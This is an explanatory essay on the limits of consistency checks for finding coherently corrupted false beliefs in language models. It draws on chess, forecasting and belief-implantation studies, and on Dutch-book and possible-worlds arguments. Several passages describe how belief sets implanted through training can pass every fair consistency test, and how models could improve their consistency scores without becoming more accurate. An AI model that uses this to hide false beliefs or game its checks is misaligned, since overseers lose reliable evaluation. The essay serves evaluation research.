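# The limits of consistency checks against coherent false beliefs in AI models

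## What do consistency checks test, and what is a coherently corrupted belief?

A consistency check is a way to look for false answers from a large language model when the tester can't compare them with the truth. This is often the case, for example when a question is about next year's election or a proof that only a handful of people could follow. The tester asks the model several related questions and compares the answers with one another, which doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

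A consistency check might miss a false belief if the model also holds all the other false beliefs that fit with it, because its answers would then agree with one another. How serious this concern is depends on what the checks compare and on what it means for a model to believe something.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed a general form of the idea and tested it first on chess. A modern chess engine plays far better than any person, so no person can judge whether its evaluation of a given position is right. But even a novice can see that, without pawns or castling, rotating the board by ninety degrees doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues gave the engine Leela Chess Zero 200,000 such positions along with their rotations and mirror images. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), its evaluations of equivalent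 positions differed by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of cases, and by more than 0.5 in roughly one case in a thousand. When the difference is more than 0.5, the engine must be badly wrong about at least one of the boards.

Consistency checks on language models work the same way. The tester asks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if the tester doesn't know them. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win without getting through. If the model answers 50% and 40%, the violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. If the test finds no violations, it shows only that the tested answers are compatible with each other.

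Testers still have a reason to take some comfort from a pass. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) likens the procedure to cross-examination, where a story becomes more credible by surviving repeated and varied questioning. The researchers put an irrelevant sentence before each question (such as one about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace) and measured how far a model's answers moved. Across 16 models, answers that moved less were more often correct, but the strength of the link varied a lot. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, the right one was more stable about 82% of the time on a set of short factual questions but only about 60% of the time on high-school statistics. Chance would give 50%.

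### What it means for a model to believe something

People who run these experiments mostly use a behavioural definition of belief, under which a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true across its answers, its reasoning and the tasks it carries out. The checks therefore don't need to settle whether a model has a mind. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) write in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that by saying a model believes a fact they mean "that it behaves as if it does". In an example from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a model that believes Paris is the capital of France names Paris when asked for the capital, and also directs a traveller from the south of France to Paris when the traveller asks only for the way to "the capital".

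A single statement is weak evidence of what a model will act on. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probabilities of future events and then had them bet on the same events. In every setting, each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time, and several strong models bet against that side more often than not. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore want several kinds of evidence before they call a belief deep. The model should use the claim in tasks only distantly related to it, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally in a similar way to things it learned in the ordinary way.

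*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) draws on philosophy to set four requirements for a model's internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. A set of beliefs is coherent if all of them could be true together or, where beliefs come in degrees, if the degrees obey the rules of probability. We can test for coherence without knowing the truth. For example, no astronomer can say whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that is 80% confident the number is even and 80% confident it is odd is incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

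Herrmann and Levinstein still think coherence is too weak to identify belief by itself. Other properties that a network might track, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence, can be about as coherent as truth. They therefore also require accuracy on questions whose answers the tester knows and has good reason to expect the model to know. An anchor is a question whose true answer the tester knows independently of the model.

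*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the usual philosophical view that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is incorrect however well it fits with other beliefs. That fit still helps it qualify as a belief. Ren and colleagues ask a model about a claim three times in neutral wording, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. This procedure counts a falsehood as a belief if it appears in all of the model's answers, but may not if it appears in only some.

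### Ignorance, lying and corruption

A model is ignorant of a matter when it has no settled answer. It may admit this or guess, and guesses tend to vary when someone repeats or rewords the question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use rewording to classify wrong answers, and find that about ten paraphrases of a question are enough for a fairly stable classification. If one of the wordings brings out the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the people who reply "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If every wording brings a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, and suspect that the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it.

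Confabulation makes ignorance hard to distinguish from false belief. A model that lacks a fact but gives the same wrong answer every time behaves as if it believed that answer, and on a behavioural definition it does believe it. A paraphrase test will tend to expose a semantic illusion, because the model's answers differ across phrasings, but it can't detect a confabulation that never varies.

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the hearer accept the statement as true. A model that faithfully states a false belief is therefore inaccurate but honest. A corrupted belief is a false belief that the model holds sincerely, because of its training or because somebody has tampered with it, so a model that states one is not lying. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related term, "delusion", for a false answer in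 which the model shows unusually high confidence. A corrupted belief is instead defined by its origin, and the model need not be especially confident in it.

Consistency checks may be less able to detect corrupted beliefs than lies. Fluri and colleagues suggest that such checks might expose lies, on the assumption that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. A lying model has to keep track of both what it believes and the story it is telling, so it may contradict itself. A model with a corrupted belief doesn't have to maintain a separate story, because it can answer each new question from what it believes, as an honest and well-informed model would.

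It can be hard to tell whether a model believes a false claim or is lying or playing a role. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini proved very difficult to talk out of the claim, and an instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the prompt had changed what the model believed than that it had made the model lie. With more theatrical prompts, such as one that casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, inviting the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. To avoid mistaking role-play for belief when they place a false fact in a prompt, Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as belief only if the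 model relies on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. The unmodified model met this standard on 9% of simple questions.

### The rules behind the checks

Consistency checks on a model's answers rely on a few rules. Below, P(A) is the probability that the model gives to a claim A. Testers get it by asking the model for a number, counting its answers over many tries, or reading the probability it assigns to the word "yes".

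| Check | Rule | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | The cup is to the right of the dog, but the dog is not to the left of the cup |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 50% that a candidate wins, 70% that somebody else does |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 50% that a team wins the tournament, 40% that it survives the group stage |
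| Product rule | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 40% that a party wins the presidency, 50% that it then also wins the Senate, 30% that it wins both (the product is 20%) |
| Repeated sampling | The same question, put many times, gets the same answer | 1912 on eighteen tries out of thirty, 1921 on the other twelve |

The consequence and product rules are cross-question rules, which relate claims with different content, whereas paraphrase and negation checks each involve a single claim. Anyone who bets on probabilities that break the probability rules can lose money for certain. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. Based on those probabilities, it should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the Republicans win,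 and 60 cents for the matching Democratic ticket. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns at most a dollar. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that one exists if and only if the beliefs are incoherent.

Paleka and colleagues score an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee against it. They allow for small inconsistencies because a model's answers vary between runs, and it might forecast 48% in one run and 50% in the next. They count a check as failed when the two parties' chances add up to about 110% or more. Forecasters that did well on the checks also tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9 for some rules but little relationship for others. However, adjusting a forecaster's answers to satisfy chosen rules did not make its forecasts more accurate, or more consistent with rules they had left out.

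Whether a model passes a consistency check depends on the exact wording of the rule. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) uses logic puzzles whose premises may settle neither a conclusion nor its opposite, and its negation measure counts a violation only when P(A) and P(not A) add up to more than 1. A model that gives 10% to each passes. The stricter rule in the table would catch that model, but not one that answers 50% to everything and so expresses no view on any question. That model would also pass the paraphrase and consequence rules. It would fail the product rule, because 50% of 50% is 25%.

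The product rule also yields Bayes' rule, which determines how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a model assigns a patient a 30% chance of diabetes, and an 80% chance of a high glucose reading if the patient has diabetes and 20% if not. Among such patients, 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% would have both diabetes and a high reading, and 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% would have a high reading without diabetes. After a high reading, the model's probability of diabetes should therefore be 24/38, or about 63%. Pal and colleagues ran this kind of check on patient records. Even the most consistent model they tested was off by about 24 percentage points from the figure its own earlier answers implied.

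Repeated sampling compares a model's answers to one question only with each other, so it is a comparatively easy test to pass. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly thirty times out of thirty. When they put misleading material in front of the questions, such as remarks from simulated colleagues who favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Perfect agreement had not revealed how easily the answers could be changed. Xu and colleagues propose also testing about eight neighbouring facts for each question, and answers did hold up better under pressure when the model got the neighbouring facts right. They call their score neighbour consistency, but it measures how often the model answers the neighbouring questions *correctly*, so it relies on anchors, in this case answers already known to be correct.

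Some methods apply such rules to a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text, rather than to its answers. For example, contrast-consistent search uses a form of the negation rule to train a small classifier on activations, without labels showing which statements are true.

### Four questions about a cake

Slocum and colleagues trained models to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. This example can illustrate how a false belief fails or passes consistency checks. Suppose a tester who knows nothing about baking, but can convert temperatures and compare numbers, asks a model four questions.

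| Question | True answer | Isolated corruption | Coherent corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does a cake bake, in Fahrenheit? | 350°F | 450°F | 450°F |
| And in Celsius? | 177°C | 177°C | 232°C |
| Is that above 400°F? | No | No | Yes |
| Is it hotter than for cookies, which bake at 375°F? | No | No | Yes |
| Contradictions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

An isolated corruption makes one belief false and leaves the related beliefs unchanged. Here it changes only the Fahrenheit answer, and the new answer contradicts each of the other three. A temperature of 450°F is 232°C, not 177°C, and it is higher than both 400°F and 375°F, contrary to the model's other two answers.

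The inconsistency appears only when a cross-question rule connects the corrupted answer with an intact one. Repeating or rewording the first question would not reveal it, because the model can answer 450°F thirty times out of thirty, give the same figure when asked how hot the oven should be for a sponge, and reply "no" when asked whether 450°F is wrong. In probabilities, the model might give 98% to the claim that cakes bake at 450°F and 3% to the claim that they bake above 400°F. Since the first claim implies the second, these probabilities violate the consequence rule.

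Counting contradictions does not reliably identify the false answer. The tester might suspect the Fahrenheit answer because it contradicts the other three, which agree with each other. But if the corruption had reached the last three questions and missed the first, the answers would be 350°F, 232°C, yes, yes. There would again be three contradictions, and the same reasoning would reject the only true answer.

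A coherent corruption makes a group of related beliefs false together, so that they remain consistent with one another. In the last column, the model correctly converts 450°F to Celsius and compares it with 400°F and with the baking temperature for cookies, which it gets right. Its only underlying error is its belief about the cake's temperature, and the answers that depend on that belief have changed to match. All four answers could be true together in a world where people bake cakes in very hot ovens. The tester finds no contradictions, just as with an uncorrupted model.

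The Fahrenheit answer is equally false in both corrupted columns. Anyone with a reliable cookbook can use the first question as an anchor and detect the error in either model without asking the other three.

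## Can a false set of beliefs pass every consistency test in principle?

A false set of beliefs can pass every consistency test as long as it describes a world that could have existed. The coherently corrupted model passed the cake questions because its answers would be right in a world with very hot ovens, and a tester who knows nothing about baking can't tell that world from ours.

Two definitions make this general. In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could have been, one that settles every question without contradiction. A test is fair if it never fails a model that tells the truth, whichever possible world the model is in. A consistency check has to be fair in this sense because it is supposed to work without the tester knowing the facts.

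1. Take a possible world that differs from the actual one, and a model that answers every question as a correct description of that other world would.
2. Suppose that some test fails this model.
3. The same test would fail a perfectly truthful model in the other world, because the two models give identical answers.
4. So the test isn't fair, and every fair test must pass the false model.

Adding tests doesn't help, because the argument applies to each of them separately. Choosing each question in light of the earlier answers doesn't help either, because a truthful model in the other world could have produced the same transcript. The answers of the model with false beliefs only have to fit some possible world, so it doesn't need a view on questions that nobody asks.

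A test that fails any model for answering 450°F isn't fair in this sense, because it uses the question as an anchor.

Philosophers know this argument as an objection to the coherence theory of truth, on which a statement is true if it fits with a suitable body of other statements. Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, objected that the theory makes a fairy story as true as a chemistry textbook, provided the story contains no contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* traces the objection to Bertrand Russell in 1907 and illustrates it with the claim that Jane Austen was hanged for murder, which fits with some set of propositions. Defenders of the theory reply that nobody believes that set, and that truth requires fit with beliefs somebody holds. Even if this reply answers Russell, it doesn't help someone testing a language model, because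 a coherently corrupted model does believe the fairy story, at least in the behavioural sense.

### Coherent probabilities and guaranteed profits

Beliefs often come in degrees, so the argument needs a version for probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a degree of belief as a price at which its holder would buy or sell a bet. In 1937 he called a set of such prices coherent if it allows no Dutch book, which is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss to one side. Prices that break the probability rules always allow a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also gives the converse, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, that prices that obey the rules never allow one.

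The converse protects a false model from a guaranteed loss, provided its probabilities are coherent. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if some claim is true, and its price in dollars equals the model's probability for that claim. Under the model's probabilities, the ticket's expected profit is zero. If those probabilities are coherent, any finite collection of such tickets also has an expected profit of zero. An amount that averages zero can't be a loss in every case, so there is at least one possible outcome in which the model doesn't lose money.

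The incoherent model from the earlier example gives 98% to the claim that cakes bake at 450°F but only 3% to the claim that they bake above 400°F. A trader can sell the model a ticket on the first claim for 98 cents and buy a ticket on the second from it for 3 cents, which puts the trader 95 cents ahead. If the first ticket pays out, so does the second, so the trader keeps at least 95 cents whatever temperature cakes bake at.

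If the model is instead coherent and gives 99% to the second claim, the same two trades cost the trader a cent, recovered only if cakes bake above 400°F but not at 450°F. Reversing the trades loses 99 cents in that case and gains a cent otherwise, so neither combination guarantees a profit.

Anyone who knows that cakes bake at 350°F can still profit by selling the coherent model the 450°F ticket for 98 cents, because the ticket will never pay out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that, in one sense of "sure loss", a bettor who gives any probability to a known falsehood is open to one. One response is to restrict the theorem to losses that don't depend on contingent facts. The theorem therefore protects the model only from traders who must arrange their bets without knowing the answer. A tester who uses only consistency checks is in the same position as those traders.

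In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the essay that first mentioned such bets, Ramsey wrote that the laws of probability "merely distinguish those sets of beliefs which obey them as consistent ones". He separated this logic of consistency from a logic of discovery. He held that new knowledge comes from perception, memory and induction, while deduction arranges what we have and removes contradictions.

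An equivalent definition of coherence connects the bets to possible worlds. In Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, a set of probabilities is consistent if someone can spread a total weight of 1 over the possible worlds so that each claim's probability equals the combined weight of the worlds where it is true. The definition doesn't require any of that weight to go to the actual world. A model can put all of it on worlds with very hot ovens and be exactly as coherent as a model that puts all of it on ours. (Two theorems about contrast-consistent search reach a related conclusion for a method that reads activations.)

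### A world with the names changed

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) automatically generated a detailed false world without contradictions. They began with about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had language models write two matching collections of 6,290 encyclopedia-style pages. One collection uses the real names. The other gives every named person, place and organisation an invented name and moves every date forward by 39 years. The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, who was born on 15 January 1935 and wrote professionally from 1955, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, who was born on 15 January 1974 and wrote professionally from 1994. Mumbai becomes Crescendo, on the continent of Nystoria.

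The facts in both collections are related in the same way, so restoring the real names and dates would turn any contradiction in the invented pages into one in the real pages. If the invented pages had Quor publishing before he was born, the real pages would have Silverberg doing the same. A check that tests only whether the facts fit together must therefore give both collections the same result. Yet a model that believed the invented pages would be wrong about almost every person and place in them.

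Gu and colleagues wanted to separate reasoning from memory and didn't try to make any model believe the invented pages, but their results still show that the invented world holds up under reasoning. They asked questions that require joining facts from several pages, such as who an actor's birth city was named after. Answering from memory, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 20 out of 100 on the real version and close to zero on the invented one. Given the relevant pages, they did at least as well on the invented version as on the real one, which the researchers attributed to having no remembered facts that might distract them. When the models had to find the pages themselves, they again did better on the real version.

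### What the remaining true beliefs rule out

The possible-worlds argument assumes that everything connected with the false belief has changed along with it. Any true beliefs left unchanged limit which false beliefs can be consistent with them. Suppose that the model with the coherent corruption also holds three true beliefs about cakes: baking one takes 35 minutes, a cake burns if it spends 35 minutes at 450°F, and a properly baked cake isn't burnt. Together, these contradict its false belief that cakes bake at 450°F. The four original questions don't reveal the contradiction, but a tester who asks about times and burning will find it, again without knowing anything about baking.

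To pass the consistency check, the model must also replace at least one of the three true beliefs with a false one. It might come to believe that cakes take only fifteen minutes, but then it must also believe that the middle of a cake sets in fifteen minutes. It might instead believe that a cake survives an hour at 450°F, but then it needs an explanation for why cookies, made of much the same ingredients, do not. The model has to replace at least one belief in every group of true beliefs that together rule out 450°F, and each replacement may contradict further groups. The replacements can stop only when the false beliefs no longer contradict anything else the model believes. Whether false beliefs spread this way when someone trains one into a real model is an empirical question.

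The model can keep its false beliefs and still accept some facts that count against them. For example, it can go on believing that cookbooks print 350°F, because it can consistently believe that all the cookbooks are wrong. As Ramsey pointed out, one can accept the premises of an inductive argument and reject its conclusion without inconsistency.

Consistency tests are somewhat stricter when they cover probabilities. Suppose that, before considering the cookbooks, the model gives 98% probability to 450°F and 2% to 350°F. It thinks there is a 90% chance that cookbooks would agree on 350°F if that were right, and a 0.1% chance if 450°F were right. Once it considers that cookbooks do agree on 350°F, Bayes' rule lowers its probability for 450°F to about 5%. To stay near 98%, it has to think that cookbooks would be about as likely to agree on 350°F either way, which means it can no longer treat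 them as evidence about cakes.

Beliefs with few connections are therefore easier to corrupt. Schlick recommended setting the fairy story on a distant star, where it can't contradict anything anyone has observed. He added that this precaution isn't strictly necessary, because the storyteller can instead demand that everyone else change their statements to fit the story. The only way he saw to prevent this was to specify some statements that must be kept and make the rest fit them. A consistency check can't choose those statements, because a contradiction doesn't show which belief to keep.

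Part of the work on *SynthWorlds* was preventing such collisions. If Vancouver becomes Metronis, then George Vancouver, for whom the city is named, has to become Altheon Metronis. Gu and colleagues left out physical measurements because an invented mountain 8,848 metres high is still recognisably Everest. They also removed pages that the element einsteinium might give away, since its name points to a physicist they had renamed. Finally, they told a language model that the names were false, asked it to identify the original of each page, and deleted every page where it succeeded.

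One true belief could still make a false set of beliefs inconsistent. Quor's page lists an award he received in 2043, and Crescendo's page dates its membership in a network of cities to 2058. A model that believed these pages and also knew today's date would contradict itself. A false belief about today's date could remove the contradiction, but most testers could easily check that belief against a calendar.

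### Logic and mathematics

The argument fails for claims that are false in every possible world. If a model gives 418 as the answer to 17 × 24, but also gives 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, its answers contradict each other. Changing one of the other answers could remove that contradiction, but each depends on simpler sums, and if those are changed to match, eventually the rules for counting must change too. Truthful people would not answer 418 in any possible world, so a test can fairly fail this model. Schlick made the same exception, allowing that truth and freedom from contradiction are the same thing only for tautologies and subjects like pure geometry.

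In chess, where Fluri and colleagues first tried consistency checks, the rules determine the result of each position under perfect play. A position is won for the player to move if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and every line of play ends in a checkmate or draw that a beginner can recognise. An engine that obeyed this rule in every position, and recognised the endings, would be right about all of them. Comparing an engine's evaluations of a position and its mirror image tests only a very small part of that requirement.

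The exception is limited because deduction can expose a false mathematical claim only if the axioms refute it. The tester and the model must also be using the same axioms. If a model says that the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, it may be describing hyperbolic geometry, which is as free of contradiction as Euclid's. Even with shared axioms, some errors can escape deduction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent and explicitly stated set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable, and a model that denied one of those statements would be wrong without contradicting the axioms.

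Even if a refutation exists, somebody has to find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. A tester who works through all possible proofs in order will eventually reach a refutation if there is one. If there isn't, the search may never end, and the tester can't tell from how long it has run whether a refutation exists.

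What counts as coherent also depends on how much logic the tester builds into the rules. The weakest version of the probability rules requires certainty only about tautologies, such as "it is raining or it isn't". Stronger versions require certainty about all logical truths, or about all necessary truths. The encyclopedia lists "nothing is both red and green all over" as a necessary truth. A model that gives this claim a probability of 90% can satisfy the weakest rules and still lose money betting against a trader who recognises that the claim must be true.

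### Contradictions that nobody finds

So far the corrupted beliefs have had to be free of contradiction. In practice, a tester asks a limited number of questions, so the beliefs need only avoid the contradictions those questions would reveal.

Checking answers in pairs can miss a contradiction that involves three of them. Georgakopoulos and colleagues open with an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in which A has a probability of 80%, B has 30%, and "if A then B" has 60%. A could be the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, and B the claim that they take less than twenty minutes. In logic, "if A then B" is true when A is false or B is true. A has a 20% probability of being false and B has a 30% probability of being true, so the conditional can't have more than 50%, and the three numbers are incoherent. Any two of them are coherent together, so a tester who compares only two answers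 at a time will pass a model that gives all three.

Twenty yes-or-no claims can be true or false in about a million combinations, and three hundred claims in more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. That alone doesn't make the problem hard, since a clever method might not need to check them all. But Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. A method fast enough for every large case would also solve a huge family of other hard problems, and nobody has found one. The result holds even when each sentence combines at most two basic claims. A computer can check such sentences quickly if they are simply true or false, so the difficulty comes from the probabilities.

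Their proof turns a colouring puzzle into a question about beliefs. Suppose a model gives each region of a map a one-third probability of being red, green or blue, and gives zero probability to any region having two colours or any two neighbours sharing one. Each region's probabilities add up to 1, so in every possible world with nonzero probability, each region has exactly one colour and the map is correctly coloured. The beliefs are therefore coherent only if a correct colouring exists. If one does, rotating its colours gives two more, and giving each of the three a weight of one third yields exactly the model's probabilities, so the beliefs are coherent.

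So the beliefs are coherent if and only if three colours are enough for the map, and deciding that for any pattern of borders is a famously difficult problem. Three colours are clearly not enough for four regions that all touch one another. With five hundred regions, the tester may have no practical way to find out whether three are enough, even though each answer looks sensible.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a consistency-checking method whose running time stays manageable when each sentence combines at most two basic claims and the links between claims never form a loop. A tester could ask only questions of that kind, but would then miss contradictions that depend on a loop.

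Checking a proof of coherence is also easier than finding one. A list of at most 101 possible worlds, with a weight for each, is enough to prove that a hundred probabilities are coherent, and anyone can check the list. A coherent false model has such a list just as a truthful one does, so the list doesn't help tell them apart. To prove *in*coherence, a trader has to show that a set of bets wins in every possible world, which may depend on a very complicated logical truth.

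The corrupted model probably doesn't face the same difficulty in keeping its answers coherent if it answers from a single picture of how things are, just as someone reading answers off a map that is already coloured doesn't have to solve the colouring puzzle. A model that invents each answer as the question comes and then tries to fix the contradictions would find it much harder to stay coherent.

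### From a possible world to a real model

None of this shows that a trained neural network can hold such a set of beliefs. A possible world is a mathematical object, but a model learns its beliefs from text, and learning might make true beliefs more likely in a way the logical argument doesn't account for. For example, true statements could be easier to learn because they all describe the same world, while mistakes differ from one another.

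Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something close to this. He trained language models from scratch on texts that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly, then measured how much probability the models gave to the correct solution, with 50% meaning no preference. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters, which is small by current standards, gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller models showed no preference on the main set of texts. When the errors all followed a coherent false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%. One set of errors generated by a single false rule did not fit this pattern. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the lengths of the solutions.

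At this scale, training partly filtered out errors that were inconsistent with each other but mostly left consistent ones in place. The false rules were mathematical, so deduction could in principle have exposed them, but the models learned them about as readily as the true ones. However, a false rule for one kind of problem is much narrower than a broad set of false beliefs, and these models had no earlier beliefs for it to contradict.

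Producing a larger false world is cheap, with model fees for building both *SynthWorlds* collections totaling $372. Getting a large language model to believe such a world is harder, because the model has already learned a great deal about the actual world, and the new beliefs would have to displace that knowledge or fit around it.

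## How much does passing the tests prove?

Researchers have mostly seen models fail consistency checks, and the failures have exposed many real errors. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used the checks to test models on chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

The chess tests went beyond rotating the board. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning, so an engine should evaluate the position the same way before and after. Its evaluation should also stay about the same after the move it recommends, and after the two sides swap set-ups. On 400,000 positions from a database of games, Leela Chess Zero's evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 19.5% of recommended moves, 6.3% of forced moves and 0.4% of swaps. Differences above 0.5 were much rarer, at most about one case in 3,000. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning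 and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

The number of failures a tester finds depends on the search method. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the positions that produce the largest disagreements. It found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random positions may therefore reflect the choice of positions as much as the engine's consistency.

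For forecasting, they tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time. They scored violations from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | Example | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | More than half of US senators in 2035 are women, or they are not | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | The same question about banana exports in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
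| Change over time | The men's 100-metre record can't get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the first three checks but only a little better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%, and performance on Bayes' rule didn't improve. A model can evidently improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general.

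In one of the legal experiments, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects and to ten altered versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. At least one decision in each of these pairs must be wrong, but the right answer might be bail for both, for neither, or only for the suspect with the better record.

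Fluri and colleagues think the failure rate was low because each record had only a few features, so the model could apply a simple rule. They point out that such decisions needn't be legally correct. For example, a model that refused bail to everyone with a previous conviction would pass all these comparisons, even if the rule were unjust.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

If consistent models also tend to be accurate, passing a consistency check is some evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured this relationship using forecasting questions whose answers became known in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended.

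The calculation of the trader's guaranteed profit assumes a market that quotes the model's probabilities as prices and adjusts each price as the trader buys or sells. Suppose the model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. The trader does best by moving the prices to about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%. For each claim, the trader earns the natural logarithm of the new probability of what actually happens divided by the old one. If the candidate wins, the trader earns ln(45/50) + ln(45/40), and if not, ln(55/50) + ln(55/60). Both sums are about 0.01, so the trader makes roughly a cent for each dollar the market's operator puts up.

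In general, if the model gives probability p to a claim and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

When p and q add up to 1, the expression in the outer brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. A contradiction of the same size yields a larger guaranteed profit when the probabilities are near certainty. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100%, and probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to ten points more, but the guaranteed profit from the first pair is more than five times as large.

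Paleka and colleagues compared this profit with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared distance between its forecasts and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A lower Brier score is better, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions written from news articles |
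|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rule check predicted forecasting accuracy best, while the negation check was misleading on the news questions. Part of the link between consistency and accuracy arises because better models are better at both. Error rates on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Together, the ten checks predicted forecasting accuracy only somewhat better than MMLU did.

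Even a strong correlation among these forecasters would be weak evidence about a coherently corrupted model. The forecasters made many careless errors of the kind that consistency checks can detect. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check 58% of the time and the paraphrase check 56% of the time on questions from forecasting sites. In such a group, fewer contradictions can easily mean fewer errors. A model whose false beliefs fit together would be an exception, and its consistency score wouldn't show that. Paleka and colleagues also warn that the correlation might not hold if developers trained models to score well on consistency, because a model can improve its score without forecasting any better.

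### Comparing what a model says with what it does

A tester can also compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works out when stated probabilities can't be the real beliefs of any rational agent.

Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in forty of them and not in the other sixty. If 30% is all the model believes about each patient's chances, the disease should be about as common among the forty as among the sixty. If it is more common among the forty, the diagnoses must have drawn on information that the stated probabilities left out. This reasoning holds whatever the model's goals are, even if the model is risk-averse or its decisions are somewhat random.

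Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. In all 16 pairings of model and task, the decisions were related to the true outcome in a way that the stated probabilities didn't explain. Adding the true outcome to the stated probability made DeepSeek-R1's decisions on fever about 23% easier to predict, but it made little or no difference in several other pairings.

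The researchers also checked that a model doesn't become less inclined to diagnose a disease as the stated probability of the disease rises. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had no significant violations. When Llama 4 Scout chose between diagnosing diabetes and ruling it out, it was significantly less inclined to diagnose it at the higher probability in half of the comparisons.

These tests can rule out that a model's stated probabilities are a rational agent's beliefs, but they can't confirm it. A model that reported random probabilities and made random diagnoses would pass the test with the hundred patients, because its decisions would be unrelated to the outcome.

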